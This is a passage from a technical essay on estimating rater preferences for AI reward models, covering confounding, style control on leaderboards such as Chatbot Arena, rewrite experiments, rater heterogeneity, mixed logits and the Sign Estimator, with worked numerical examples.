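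The gain on Hard also doesn't test the weights independently, because the researchers chose them using RM-Bench's own splits. On another benchmark, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The weights did carry over to smaller and larger Gemma models without being recalculated, so they seem to reflect something about the training pairs and not just about one network. As a side effect, accuracy collapsed on safety prompts that a chatbot ought to answer, which the researchers traced to a small class of training pairs. Separate targets for each subject area raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

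### When a preference is a causal effect

A developer who asks what would happen if answers became longer is asking a causal question. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, by Katarzyna Kobalczyk and Mihaela van der Schaar, sets out what must be true for developers to answer such questions from ratings. They treat showing someone a prompt and two answers as a treatment, like giving a patient a drug. Each rater has a potential preference for every pair they might have seen, but the data include only their preference for the pair they saw.

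Three assumptions identify the average preference for any pair of answers. Consistency means that the recorded label is the rater's preference for the pair shown. Unconfoundedness means that raters' potential preferences are unrelated to which prompts and answers they receive. Positivity means that every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing. The log odds that raters choose answer y over y′ then equal the difference in reward between them.

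These assumptions are about whole answers, so if a company assigned prompts and answers to raters at random, it would learn how much people prefer one text to another, but not how much of that preference is due to length. The third assumption also cannot be met literally, because nobody can collect ratings for every possible text.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add two assumptions in order to draw any conclusions about unseen answers. Latent sufficiency holds if the reward depends on the text only through a limited set of features. Latent positivity holds if every combination of those features can occur. Latent sufficiency rules out an omitted attribute if the learner finds all the features, but they warn that missing even one leads to omitted-variable bias. Latent positivity is harder to satisfy when features are correlated, and complete answers, for example, are rarely succinct.

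Their first experiment measured how much such correlations harm the reward model. It used UltraFeedback, a data set that scores each answer from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and again for following instructions. They defined the true reward as a quarter of the truthfulness score plus three-quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to label each pair of answers. The reward model received only the texts and labels. The training sets differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated. One test set had the same correlation as the training set, and the other had a negative correlation, so more truthful answers tended to follow instructions less well.

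| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, same correlation in the test | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy, negative correlation in the test | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

The second test is harder even when the training scores are uncorrelated, probably because opposing scores bring the two answers' rewards closer together. Correlation in the training scores therefore accounts for the drop from 64.5% to 57.8%. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would have seen a drop of less than two points. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so this is not an extreme case.

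The labels came from a formula, so the experiment doesn't show how people weigh truthfulness. None of the correlations is perfect, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that unlimited data would separate the two features, so the experiment doesn't involve a failure of identification either.

### Raters who write their own prompts

Many companies collect preferences by asking users which of two answers to their question is better. This can violate unconfoundedness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about specialised topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model that pools everyone's ratings may learn that jargon is good in answers about specialised topics. A patient who asks about one will then get an answer written for doctors.

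Their second experiment simulated this with HH-RLHF, a data set in two halves. In one, people asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, and the less harmful answer is labelled as better. Other researchers had already added synthetic labels, so every pair of answers had one label for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied ρ, the probability that a rater's objective matched the type of prompt. At ρ = 1, the data resembled the original data, with helpfulness ratings only for ordinary requests. At ρ = 0.5, the objective was unrelated to the prompt. They trained three kinds of reward model, all of which used the rater's objective. The simplest took the objective as an extra input. The second computed one representation of the text and passed it to a separate output layer for each objective. The third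 added a network that predicted the objective from that representation, and trained the representation to make this prediction difficult.

At ρ = 1, all three models scored just under 55% on pairs where the objective and the prompt didn't match, barely better than chance. The training data contained no helpfulness ratings of answers to harmful prompts, and no architecture could make up for that. Accuracy rose when the training data included some mismatched examples, and the second model did significantly better than the first. The third did better still, especially when confounding was strong.

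These gains depend on knowing each rater's objective, but companies usually don't know it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for their reasons or inferring their objectives from past behaviour. Randomly assigning prompts to raters would prevent this kind of confounding, but people would then have to judge answers to questions they didn't ask and may not understand.

### Style control on leaderboards

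Public leaderboards also let people write their own prompts. However, they mostly choose the two competing chatbots at random, so who is voting has nothing to do with which chatbots compete. To separate a chatbot's quality from its style, several leaderboards fit

log odds that A's answer wins = β_A − β_B + γ·z

Here β is a constant for each system, z lists the style differences between the two answers, and γ holds the style coefficients. The leaderboard ranks systems by β.

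LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this method, called style control, to Chatbot Arena. The style variables are length, lists, headers and bold text. For each variable, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 (0.33). LMSYS then standardises the result, so each coefficient is the change in log odds for a difference of one standard deviation.

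In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone, using a language model to classify tone on a five-step scale.

| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emoji | not included | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | not included | 0.029 |
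| Negative tone | not included | −0.043 |

A coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has 28% higher odds of winning. If the two systems are otherwise equal, the longer answer wins 56% of the time. The coefficients depend on which other variables are in the model. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

Modest coefficients can still change a system's rank by several places when scores are close together. In the 2024 ranking, style control lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Controlling for tone and emoji as well lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7.

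*RSI Arena* (2026) reports that style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, and applies the same method to its own votes. Its length coefficient was 0.169 in one stage, with a 95% interval that includes zero, and 0.394 in the next. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also controls for loading time, which voters experience but which does not appear in transcripts.

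The method has a precedent in automatic evaluation. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a statistical model to a language model's preferences, then predicts what they would be if the two answers were equally long. This raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena didn't yet adjust for length, so the improvement suggests that the automatic judge had favoured long answers more than human voters did, though the voters may have had the same bias to a lesser degree.

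The largest recent ranking shifts come from Compar:IA, a French government leaderboard. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, report that turning on style control in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

### When a system's longer answers are also its better ones

A system's constant absorbs the average quality of its answers, much as a car's item constant absorbs its unrecorded comfort, but it doesn't absorb differences among those answers. If the omitted value of a system's answers rises with their length at a slope δ, the style coefficient converges to w + δ instead of w, ignoring attenuation. This error carries over into the ranking.

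Suppose voters don't care about length but value each unit of coverage at 1. In every system's answers, an extra hundred words brings one more unit of coverage. System S writes 200 words more than system T on average, so its answers cover two more units, and it wins 88% of the time. In the style-control regression, the coefficient on length is 1 per hundred words. Style control therefore attributes S's whole lead of 2 to length and ranks the systems as equal, even though voters preferred S for its coverage.

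If systems instead write longer answers when they lack the correct one, δ is negative. The coefficient on length is then too low, so the adjusted ranking still rewards padding.

LMSYS acknowledged this problem from the start. It gave the example of an answer that works through a question step by step, which makes it both longer and more likely to be right.

Zilinskas and colleagues analysed about 127,000 votes on 116 systems in the French data, using 13 measures of formatting, length and language. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 29% higher odds of winning without system constants, and 11% higher odds with them. Much of the raw association therefore came from differences between systems. The remaining 11% could reflect a taste for bold text, or it could arise because a system's better-organised answers use more of it.

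Results by type of task suggest that some formatting is useful in itself. More code blocks were associated with 13% higher odds of winning when users asked for code and 6% lower odds when they asked for a piece of writing. A single coefficient for all tasks would miss this difference, and the overall estimate for code blocks was close to zero. The figures by task are exploratory because the researchers sorted the prompts with simple keyword rules.

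If style control removed only bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests that have right answers. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven benchmarks, and their results show no sign of it. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven, for example from 0.717 to 0.703 for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, though the drops were all small enough to be chance. Adding controls for length and language lowered the correlation with that index further, to 0.635. Benchmarks don't measure everything users want, and the index had no matching scores for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, the two systems that moved furthest in the live ranking.

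Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the style coefficient cannot be identified if every answer has its own constant to fully absorb its quality. If the coefficient on length falls by d and each answer's constant rises by d times its length, every answer's total utility stays the same, so no comparison can distinguish the new values from the old ones. They confirmed this with language models as judges. In 48 sets of comparisons, the data fitted every value of the coefficient equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

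Software will usually produce an estimate anyway, because analysts add a prior or penalty that favours small parameters. Xu and colleagues show that the estimate then depends on an assumption that quality is unrelated to length, just as Berry and colleagues assumed that a car's unrecorded quality was unrelated to its horsepower. In one simulation, the correction improved the choice of best answers when the correlation between quality and length was below about 0.45 and worsened it above that. In other set-ups, the threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60. In a collection of summaries with human quality scores, where longer summaries were better, the correction reduced the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

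Answer order doesn't have this problem, because the same answer can appear first or second without changing its quality. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this to estimate how strongly language models acting as judges favour the first answer. Its results also confirm the attenuation formula's main prediction outside a simulation. Even when each pair appears equally often in both orders, leaving position out of the model multiplies a judge's estimated response to quality by about 1 − D², where D is the difference between how often the judge picks the first and the second of two equally good answers. A judge that picks the first 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so its estimated response is only 36% of the true one. Across 15 judges, the observed and predicted shrinkage correlated at 0.99 on a logarithmic scale.

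### Rewriting the answer

Rewriting makes length more like position, because the same content can then appear at two lengths. If the two versions have the same omitted value ξ, it cancels from the comparison:

log odds that the long version wins = w·(x_long − x_short)

The correlation between length and quality in ordinary answers no longer matters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend such interventions for the same reason.

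Xu and colleagues tested the idea on answers assembled from true and false statements. The long version of each answer had the same statements as the short one, plus authoritative-sounding clauses with no content. The researchers collected 20,880 verdicts from four language models, in 24 sets. The length coefficient was identified in every set when the analysis gave both versions of an answer the same constant, but in none when it gave each version its own.

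Their tests also show that "length" covers more than one attribute, because the effect of adding words depends on which words are added. GPT-4o-mini preferred the version with authoritative-sounding clauses in every pair with equal content, but it penalised obvious filler. A developer therefore has to test the kind of lengthening that training is likely to produce. Stronger judges seem less swayed by length. By a cruder measure, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1 had almost no preference for longer answers, although the researchers tested Opus on only one set.

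All of these judges were language models, but Wu and Aji also used people in *Style Over Substance*. They had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers they had created. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. When raters miss errors like these, the ratings themselves are wrong, and even a reward model with perfect knowledge of the facts would learn to tolerate the errors.

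RM-Bench is also a rewrite experiment, with reward models in place of raters, and it shows how hard it is to change only one attribute. A language model produced the short answers by condensing detailed ones, which must remove some useful detail. A reward model that prefers a detailed wrong answer to a short correct one may therefore be responding to the detail rather than to length. In the formatting comparisons, the formatted answers are originals and the plain ones are rewrites, so any other change made in rewriting also counts as an effect of formatting.

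Both weaknesses bring the bias back. If the rewrite changes the omitted value by κ for each unit of length it adds, the estimate is w + κ. More ratings don't remove κ, because it comes from the rewriter. An expansion that adds real coverage causes the same bias as the instruction to be brief that also removes evidence. An imperfect rewrite still reduces the bias if κ is closer to zero than the corresponding slope in natural answers.

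Developers can cancel out changes that a rewriter makes both when lengthening and when shortening an answer by comparing the two rewrites with each other. Suppose each extra hundred words lowers an answer's utility to raters by 1, and the rewriter always improves the prose by an amount worth 0.4. Adding a hundred words to the original then changes its utility by −1 + 0.4 = −0.6, so the estimated weight is −0.6 per hundred words. Cutting a hundred words changes it by 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, which gives an estimate of −1.4. Such a disagreement is a sign that the rewriter may have changed more than length. The longer rewrite has a utility 2 lower than the shorter one and is 200 words longer, which gives the correct weight of −1. This comparison doesn't remove changes that the rewriter makes only when expanding, such as adding evidence.

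A test on human voters would not need to be large. Suppose the 11% increase in odds for bold text in the French data is entirely causal. If two versions of an answer differed by one standard deviation in bold text, the bolder one would then win 52.6% of the time. Detecting this with the usual 80% power takes about 2,900 independent votes, around 2% of the votes Zilinskas and colleagues had. LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and formatting. Two years later, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed.

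### Proposals for instruments

The random choice of which version to show is itself an instrument, and an unusually strong one, because it determines the attribute completely. Other proposals would act on the chatbot before it writes. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests randomly assigning templates that constrain an answer's format independently of its content. With Z for the template, D for the response and Y for the rater's preference, the estimate is

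τ = Cov(Z, Y) / Cov(Z, D)

Economists use this ratio to find the effect of price, but the proposal leaves two difficulties unresolved. D has to be a number, and a response is a text, so the analyst must first choose an attribute to measure, and that choice determines which effect the template can be used to estimate. Fokoué wants to estimate the effect of the response's quality, and therefore assumes that the template affects preferences only through quality and not through surface features. But a template that changes only the format affects preferences through surface features, so it would be a valid instrument for formatting and would provide no information about the value of correctness.

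Even for formatting, a template has the same weakness as the generator settings considered for the television method, because a chatbot that must answer in three bullet points may also leave out content.

Fokoué presents the formula as a remedy for reward hacking but gives no estimates from ratings. No one appears to have published a reward model fitted to real human ratings with this kind of instrument, so it is unknown whether this approach works better than ordinary training.

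A template would also need more data than a rewrite. If it shifts bold text by only half a standard deviation on average, the effect on votes is half as large, and detecting it takes about four times as many votes, or 11,500 in the French example. A large leaderboard can collect that many. Finding an instrument for correctness is harder, because it would have to make answers right or wrong at random without changing how they read. An experimenter can do that by planting errors, as Wu and Aji did, but this covers only the kinds of errors the experimenter thinks of.

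## Raters who notice or value different attributes

In the examples so far, an omitted attribute is worth the same to every rater. In practice, a doctor may notice a wrong dose that a patient misses, and a researcher may want detail that annoys someone in a hurry. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a rating but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes omitted attributes of the answer and facts about the rater, such as expertise, purpose and values.

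In one example, a company's chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for those who need the money.

### Counting wins

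The next example uses numbers from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues. Raters compare three answers to a medical question: a technical one (A), a plain one (B) and a generic one (C). The table shows what each answer is worth to three groups of raters.

| Share of raters | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

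If everyone picks the answer worth more to them, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. On average, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B wins 65% and C wins 25%. Ranking options by average win rate is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to everyone's ratings ranks answers by Borda count, if raters compare all pairs equally often and the model can give each answer any score. At the minimum of the loss, the model's predicted number of wins for each answer equals the actual number. Predicted wins rise with an answer's score, so answers with more wins get higher scores. Here the scores are 1.17 for B, 1.03 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that B beats A 54% of the time, although 60% of raters choose A and A has more than twice the average utility.

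The ranking of A and B depends on C, since A would have ranked first if raters had compared only A and B. This dependence gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 35%, and A would rank first.

Average utility isn't obviously the right goal either, since it can let a few people with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else. A developer who wants to maximise it generally can't learn it from comparisons. Suppose half of the raters value B at 3 more than A and the other half value it at 1 less, so B is better by 1 on average. If the numbers are instead 1 more and 3 less, B is worse by 1 on average. Raters split evenly in both cases, so even unlimited comparisons would not tell them apart. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also states this impossibility for anonymous ratings, and shows that DPO follows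 the Borda count too.

The standard fit ranks answers by average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent across answers and have the same distribution for each answer. In the medical example the distributions differ, because the technical answer divides raters much more than the plain one.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one data set

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on HH-RLHF, a data set of separate helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. The two kinds of rating used different kinds of prompts, so a reward model could predict the objective from the prompt. To prevent this, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective. They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. Each pair had one safe answer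 and one harmful one.

| Training labels and scoring | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of a distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of a distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each answer a probability distribution over ten possible scores instead of a single score. A helpful but harmful answer should have a wide distribution, because it does well on one objective and badly on the other. Scoring each answer by the value its distribution exceeds 99% of the time penalises this spread.

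The method also estimates the share of variation in utility that the model's inputs explain. This share was 0.63 for the helpfulness labels, 0.53 for the harmlessness labels, and 0.41 for the mixture of the two. The lower share for the mixture allowed the method to detect the hidden context without data on which objective each label followed.

The researchers created this hidden context by relabelling the data, and they tested only reward models, not chatbots trained with them. The method also treats the values of the two answers in a pair as independent draws, but one person judges both, so someone who dislikes jargon will mark down both answers if both contain it.

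### When similar answers split the vote

Differences among raters cause another problem when people choose from more than two options. The plain logit assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), meaning that the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is available. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate the problem with guesses at someone's favourite pet. If people choose "dog" and "cat" equally often, and "feline" is as popular as "cat", the logit predicts that adding "feline" will reduce the share choosing "dog" from a half to a third. But dog lovers have no reason to switch, so "dog" will keep its half and the cat lovers will divide between "cat" and "feline".

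One experiment showed that differences in what raters look for can reverse a learned reward. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5's answers were usually concise, while GPT-4's were more informative. GPT-4 also acted as the raters and was instructed to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time.

When each training query contained one answer of each kind, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each query contained one concise answer and three informative ones, accuracy fell below 50%, although the simulated raters still chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. The three informative answers split that 70%, so each won about 23% of the time, while the concise answer won about 30%. A logit model that matches these shares must score the concise answer highest.

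Ordinary pairwise ratings avoid this problem, but splitting a choice among four answers into pairs does not. Suppose the learner records the chosen answer as beating each of the other three. In 100 queries, the 30 choices of the concise answer produce 90 wins over informative answers, while the 70 choices of an informative answer produce only 70 wins over the concise one. Asking raters to rank all four answers would solve the problem, because the informative answers would then beat the concise one 210 times and lose to it 90 times.

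### Random coefficients

Economists handle such cases with random coefficients, attribute weights that vary across people. Combining them with a logit gives the mixed logit. Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (2004), in *Differentiated Products Demand Systems from a Combination of Micro and Macro Data*, applied one to 203 vehicles sold in the United States in 1993. With a single attribute x, the utility of vehicle j to household i is

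U_ij = δ_j + (b·z_i + s·ν_i)·x_j + ε_ij

Here δ_j is the item constant and z_i lists the household's recorded traits, such as income and family size. The term ν_i covers everything unrecorded that affects the household's taste for x, and s is the spread of that taste. If x is the number of seats, ν_i might reflect a need to drive a children's baseball team.

For a household with known z and ν, the choice probabilities follow the plain logit. The analyst doesn't know ν, so the predicted market share is an average over many simulated households:

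s_j ≈ (1/R) Σ P_j(z_r, ν_r)

Berry and colleagues drew z from a government household survey and generated ν at random, mostly from a normal distribution. They guessed b and s, then adjusted the item constants until the predicted shares matched actual sales. They then compared other predictions with the data, such as how strongly family size is correlated with vehicle size, and repeated the process with new guesses until the predictions fitted as well as possible.

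The averaging removes IIA from the predicted market shares, although each simulated household still follows a plain logit. If a minivan is withdrawn, its buyers are likely to choose another minivan, as with the self-help books.

### What second choices reveal

It is hard to tell from market shares alone how much tastes vary. If a fifth of buyers choose minivans, they may love minivans or may just have found a good deal. Berry and colleagues used a General Motors survey that asked 37,500 recent buyers what they would have bought if their vehicle had been unavailable. Of 469 people who bought a full-size GMC pickup, 222 named the Chevrolet version. Of 137 Jeep Grand Cherokee buyers, 75 named the Ford Explorer.

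A logit with recorded household traits but no random coefficients did very badly on this test. For all ten cars the researchers examined, from the tiny Geo Metro to a luxury Lexus, it predicted that the most common second choice would be a full-size Ford pickup. IIA implies nearly the same result, because under IIA a popular vehicle is everyone's most likely substitute. Income, age and family size did not explain enough of the differences in taste to change the prediction.

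The full model's predicted second choice was the most common one in the data for 9 of 17 vehicles, and among the top three for 15. A version with random coefficients but no household traits matched the most common choice for 12 vehicles, but made two large errors. Unlike the book experiment, this study used second choices to estimate the model, so the agreement is not an independent test. But the second-choice data were essential, because when the researchers tried to fit the full model to first choices alone, very different parameters fitted almost equally well.

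### Several ratings from one person

Reward learners can get similar information from several ratings by the same person. Suppose raters compare many pairs in which one answer is 100 words longer, and choose the longer answer half the time. This has at least three possible explanations. Raters may have no preference and choose at random. Half of them may like length and half dislike it, with weights of 2 and −2 per hundred words. Or they may ignore length but agree about an omitted attribute, worth 2 to everyone, that favours the longer answer in half the pairs.

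| Explanation | Two raters agree on the same pair | One rater makes the same choice, longer or shorter, in two different pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite tastes in length | 50% | 79% |
| Omitted attribute valued alike | 79% | 50% |

The three explanations produce the same data when each person gives only one anonymous rating and no pair is repeated. Adding pairs with other differences in length would not separate the first two, because the opposite tastes would still cancel out. Researchers can detect a spread of tastes by linking each person's ratings, and an omitted attribute of the answers by having several people rate the same pairs.

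*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) similarly concludes that anonymous either-or ratings can't distinguish between the first two explanations, even with a better estimator. Raters may have lasting differences, or they may have been forced to choose between answers they wouldn't otherwise rank. Another check is to show a rater the same pair twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats inconsistent responses to a repeated question as one sign that the rater has no real preference, and suggests excluding such ratings or giving them less weight.

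*MixDPO* (2026) applies the mixed logit to reward learning. It replaces the fixed parameter in DPO that sets how sensitive choices are to reward with one drawn from a distribution. The paper cites McFadden and Train's result that a mixed logit can approximate any random utility model. This flexibility is useful, but it can't determine which distribution of tastes is correct when several fit the same ratings.

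### The Sign Estimator

A developer may care only about the average weight raters give each attribute. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that the standard fit gets this average wrong because it counts people with strong, consistent preferences too little.

Suppose half of the raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 4, and the other half care only about politeness, with a weight of 1. The learner's representation includes both attributes. The differences between paired answers on each attribute are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the two attributes are unrelated. The average weights across all raters are 2 for accuracy and 0.5 for politeness, a ratio of 4 to 1.

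Aouad and colleagues prove that when attribute differences are normally distributed, the fitted weights are proportional to

average over raters of [P(1 − P) × the rater's weights]

where P(1 − P) is itself an average over pairs, and P is the probability that the rater chooses the first answer. It is largest for people whose choices are hard to predict. In the example it is 0.21 for those who care about politeness and 0.09 for those who care about accuracy, so the fitted ratio is only 1.8 to 1. Someone with a weight of 4 already picks the more accurate answer nearly every time, and doubling the weight would hardly change their choices. The fit therefore registers little of the strength of their preference.

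The Sign Estimator ignores the margin of a vote and chooses the weights whose predicted winner matches as many individual ratings as possible. In the example, a majority prefers answer A exactly when A's advantage to one group exceeds its disadvantage to the other, which is also when A has the higher average utility. The estimator therefore recovers the ratio of 4 to 1.

In general, the Sign Estimator requires deviations from the average taste to be symmetric, meaning that each deviation is as likely as its opposite. The normal random coefficients that economists often use satisfy this. Suppose instead that 70% of raters value A above B by 1 and 30% value it below B by 5. A is then worse by 0.8 on average but wins 51% of the time. Aouad and colleagues use a similar example to criticize the standard fit, but the Sign Estimator would also wrongly rank A above B, because A wins most comparisons.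 The Pell Grant case has the same form.

A test of the Sign Estimator used 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs. With 200,000 ratings, the angle between the estimated weights and the true average weights was 63° with the standard fit and 41° with the Sign Estimator. The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the average preference fell from about 13% to under 8%. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method tolerates some violation of it.

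The researchers also tried a method that groups raters using several ratings from each person, then fits a separate reward model to each group. Two groups gave better results than the standard fit, but three or five gave worse results than two, and the Sign Estimator beat them all. More detailed models of raters can lose accuracy when people supply only five ratings each, as they did here. The Sign Estimator's error shrinks slowly, roughly as the cube root of the number of ratings. It is also hard to optimise exactly, so the researchers used a smooth approximation.

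Averaging the raters' weights is also a problematic target. Weights are measured relative to taste noise, so a careful reader appears to have larger weights than a careless one with the same tastes, and therefore has more influence on the average. We can't tell from any number of ratings whether someone cares more or just pays closer attention.

### Attention

Xing models attention explicitly. The log odds of choosing answer A over B are

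η + β·(R_A − R_B)

where R is the reward the rater would assign after careful thought, β is how much attention the pair receives, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the first or more familiar-looking answer. A 50-50 split could mean that the answers are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that raters didn't notice.

Xing derives a test for whether a single reward can fit such ratings exactly. The log odds around every loop of answers must add up to zero. In the earlier example where uneven attention reversed a ranking, if the log odds are 0.4 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C, the loop from A to B to C and back to A adds up to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, so no single reward fits exactly.

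If β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the sum is always zero, and the fit recovers the true reward up to scale. But the sum can also be zero when the fitted reward is wrong. For example, if raters always favour a confident tone by the same amount, the model adds that amount to the reward of every confident answer.

The Chatbot Arena votes fail the test by a small margin. The circular part accounts for 4.2% of the variation in log odds, whereas chance alone would produce 2.5% on average. Fitting a single score to each chatbot loses only about 0.003 bits of information per vote.

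Even ratings that pass the test do not determine reward, attention and defaults separately. Log odds of 1 in A's favour could come from a reward difference of 1 with β = 1, or from a difference of 4 with β = 0.25. With a default of 2 in A's favour, A could be worse by 1. If there are no defaults but attention can differ freely between pairs, the ratings determine which answer in each pair is better, but not by how much.

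Xing proposes recording how long raters take to choose. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference was known. They took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time contained 0.035 bits. The same difference also affected some participants' choices six times as strongly as others'.

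Response times may work less well for chatbot answers, because a rater who overlooks a wrong date can choose quickly, just like one who sees an obvious difference. Xing also suggests interventions that raise attention. For example, a developer could give a random half of the raters a list of checked facts. If the votes of raters with the list split 90 to 10 while the other raters' votes split evenly, the answers differ in something that raters care about but tend to miss.

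### A quality that everyone values

None of these rater models corrects for an omitted attribute that everyone values and that correlates with a represented one. Suppose the raters of world 2 all value coverage as before but differ in how much they dislike length, with an average weight of −1 per hundred words. Someone whose true weight on length is w_i then chooses as if it were w_i + 2, because longer answers tend to cover more. With several ratings per person, a mixed logit can recover how much the weights on length vary, but it will put their average at +1 instead of −1. The Sign Estimator will also favour length, because the majority prefers longer answers in the data.

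The 2004 car study had the same limit. Second choices helped to identify how tastes vary, but not the average weight on price, because each vehicle had only one price and that price could depend on its unrecorded quality. When Berry and colleagues used instruments without an assumption about how carmakers set prices, the standard error was ten times the size of the estimate. With a pricing assumption, they estimated an average weight of −3.58. They needed a weight of −11 to match General Motors staff's view of how total vehicle sales respond to price. At −11, the average vehicle's sales are 2.7 times as sensitive to its own price as they are at −3.58.

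The predicted substitutes were nearly the same whichever value was used for the average weight on price. General Motors could therefore predict what Oldsmobile buyers would buy instead if it closed the brand, even without knowing that weight, but it couldn't predict the effect of a price rise. Similarly, a developer who knew how raters differ could choose among existing answers for each kind of user, but wouldn't know whether padding those answers would please anyone.
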